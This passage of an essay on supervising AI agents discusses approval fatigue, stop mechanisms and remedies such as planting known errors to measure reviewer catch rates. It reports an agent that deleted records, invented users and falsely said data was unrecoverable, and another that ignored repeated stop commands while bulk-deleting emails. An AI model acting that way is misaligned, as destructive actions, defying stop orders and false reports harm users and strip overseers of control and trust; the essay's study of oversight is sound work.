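People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. In its discussion of trustworthy agents, Anthropic says that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests and that they usually most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. However, users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds rather than because they have found an error, and the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* often made good plans worse.

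The student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) gives another reason to look beyond single actions. People ask for an outcome but approve operations, and a series of acceptable operations can lead to an outcome that nobody wanted. Huang criticises Article 14 for not specifying the level at which oversight has to work. In one of the essay's examples, an investor used an agent from the software company Replit to build a database application. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users and wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data.

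That example doesn't fit the argument very well, because deleting the records was itself dangerous, and a good check on single actions could have stopped it. A clearer case would be an agent that makes 30 sensible changes to a billing program, after which customers can see one another's invoices. No single request would look dangerous, so someone would have to log in as a customer and check what they could see.

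If people don't approve each action, they need to be able to stop the agent. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she shut down the program. An agent may not follow an instruction to stop, but ending the program or cancelling its password doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. A firm should therefore test its method of stopping an agent before relying on it.

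Even with a working stop button, a person monitoring an agent will be too late to stop an action that takes a second and can't be undone. Monitoring suits an agent that is editing files with a backup, while requiring approval makes more sense for the few actions that move money or delete the only copy of something. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. If there are only a few approval requests, the person may also still read each one before approving it.

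### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that repeated approvals wear people out, but they blame the design of the agents. In their view, developers build agents to present their activity quickly and in bulk instead of helping people understand it. Supervisors have to pursue their own goals, judge each step and foresee its consequences all at once. As they hand over more work, they also lose the skill to judge it, much as Bainbridge described.

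AI agents add a risk that Bainbridge's plants didn't have, because developers may train the next version of an agent on people's approvals. A tired supervisor approves whatever is confident and easy to skim, so this training could produce agents whose mistakes are even easier to approve. This is a hypothesis, although the study by Wen and colleagues of models trained on human ratings gives some reason to take it seriously.

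Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and needs its user to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. But some of their evidence for lasting damage to people's thinking comes from users' own reports and early brain measurements, so it is too soon to say how much skill supervisors lose or how quickly.

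The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include asking supervisors to record a view before they see the agent's, grouping related changes into one review, and using software to check whatever doesn't need judgement. Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and assign reviews to people who don't gain from approval. Mitchell and colleagues drew these ideas from research on automation and decision-making, and call for testing them with agents.

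The evidence is uneven. In the heart-sound trial, recording a view first did not work. Software checks did very well in Anthropic's study, at least on clearly dangerous commands. In the 2026 meta-analysis, giving people and AI different parts of the work was associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. The 2024 review had only four effect sizes for a fixed division of labour, and their average (+0.22) could easily have been due to chance.

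AI explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 update, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This doesn't show that explanations help a supervisor catch errors, because a good explanation of a correct answer would also raise average performance.

Refusals fell during Anthropic's sessions, which is a reason to try breaks, but the study didn't test whether a break restores attention. Bainbridge's work gives a good reason to practise without AI, though this takes up some of the time that the agent saves the firm.

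Neely recommends planting known errors in the work to see whether reviewers catch them, as do Mitchell and colleagues. Anthropic's study was in effect a large test of this kind. Planted errors let a firm estimate what share of errors its reviewers miss, which it can't calculate if it knows only about the errors they caught. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A firm can reduce that problem by telling reviewers that it plants errors, and by removing any they miss before the work goes out.

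The test can be small. If the billing firm's developer catches 12 of 30 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between about 25% and 58%. Even the low end is above one in six, the rate above which a ten-minute check of the refund job is worthwhile. Which errors the firm plants matters more than exactly how many. Some of the defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were far harder to find than others, so a firm that plants only obvious mistakes will think its reviewers are much better than they are.
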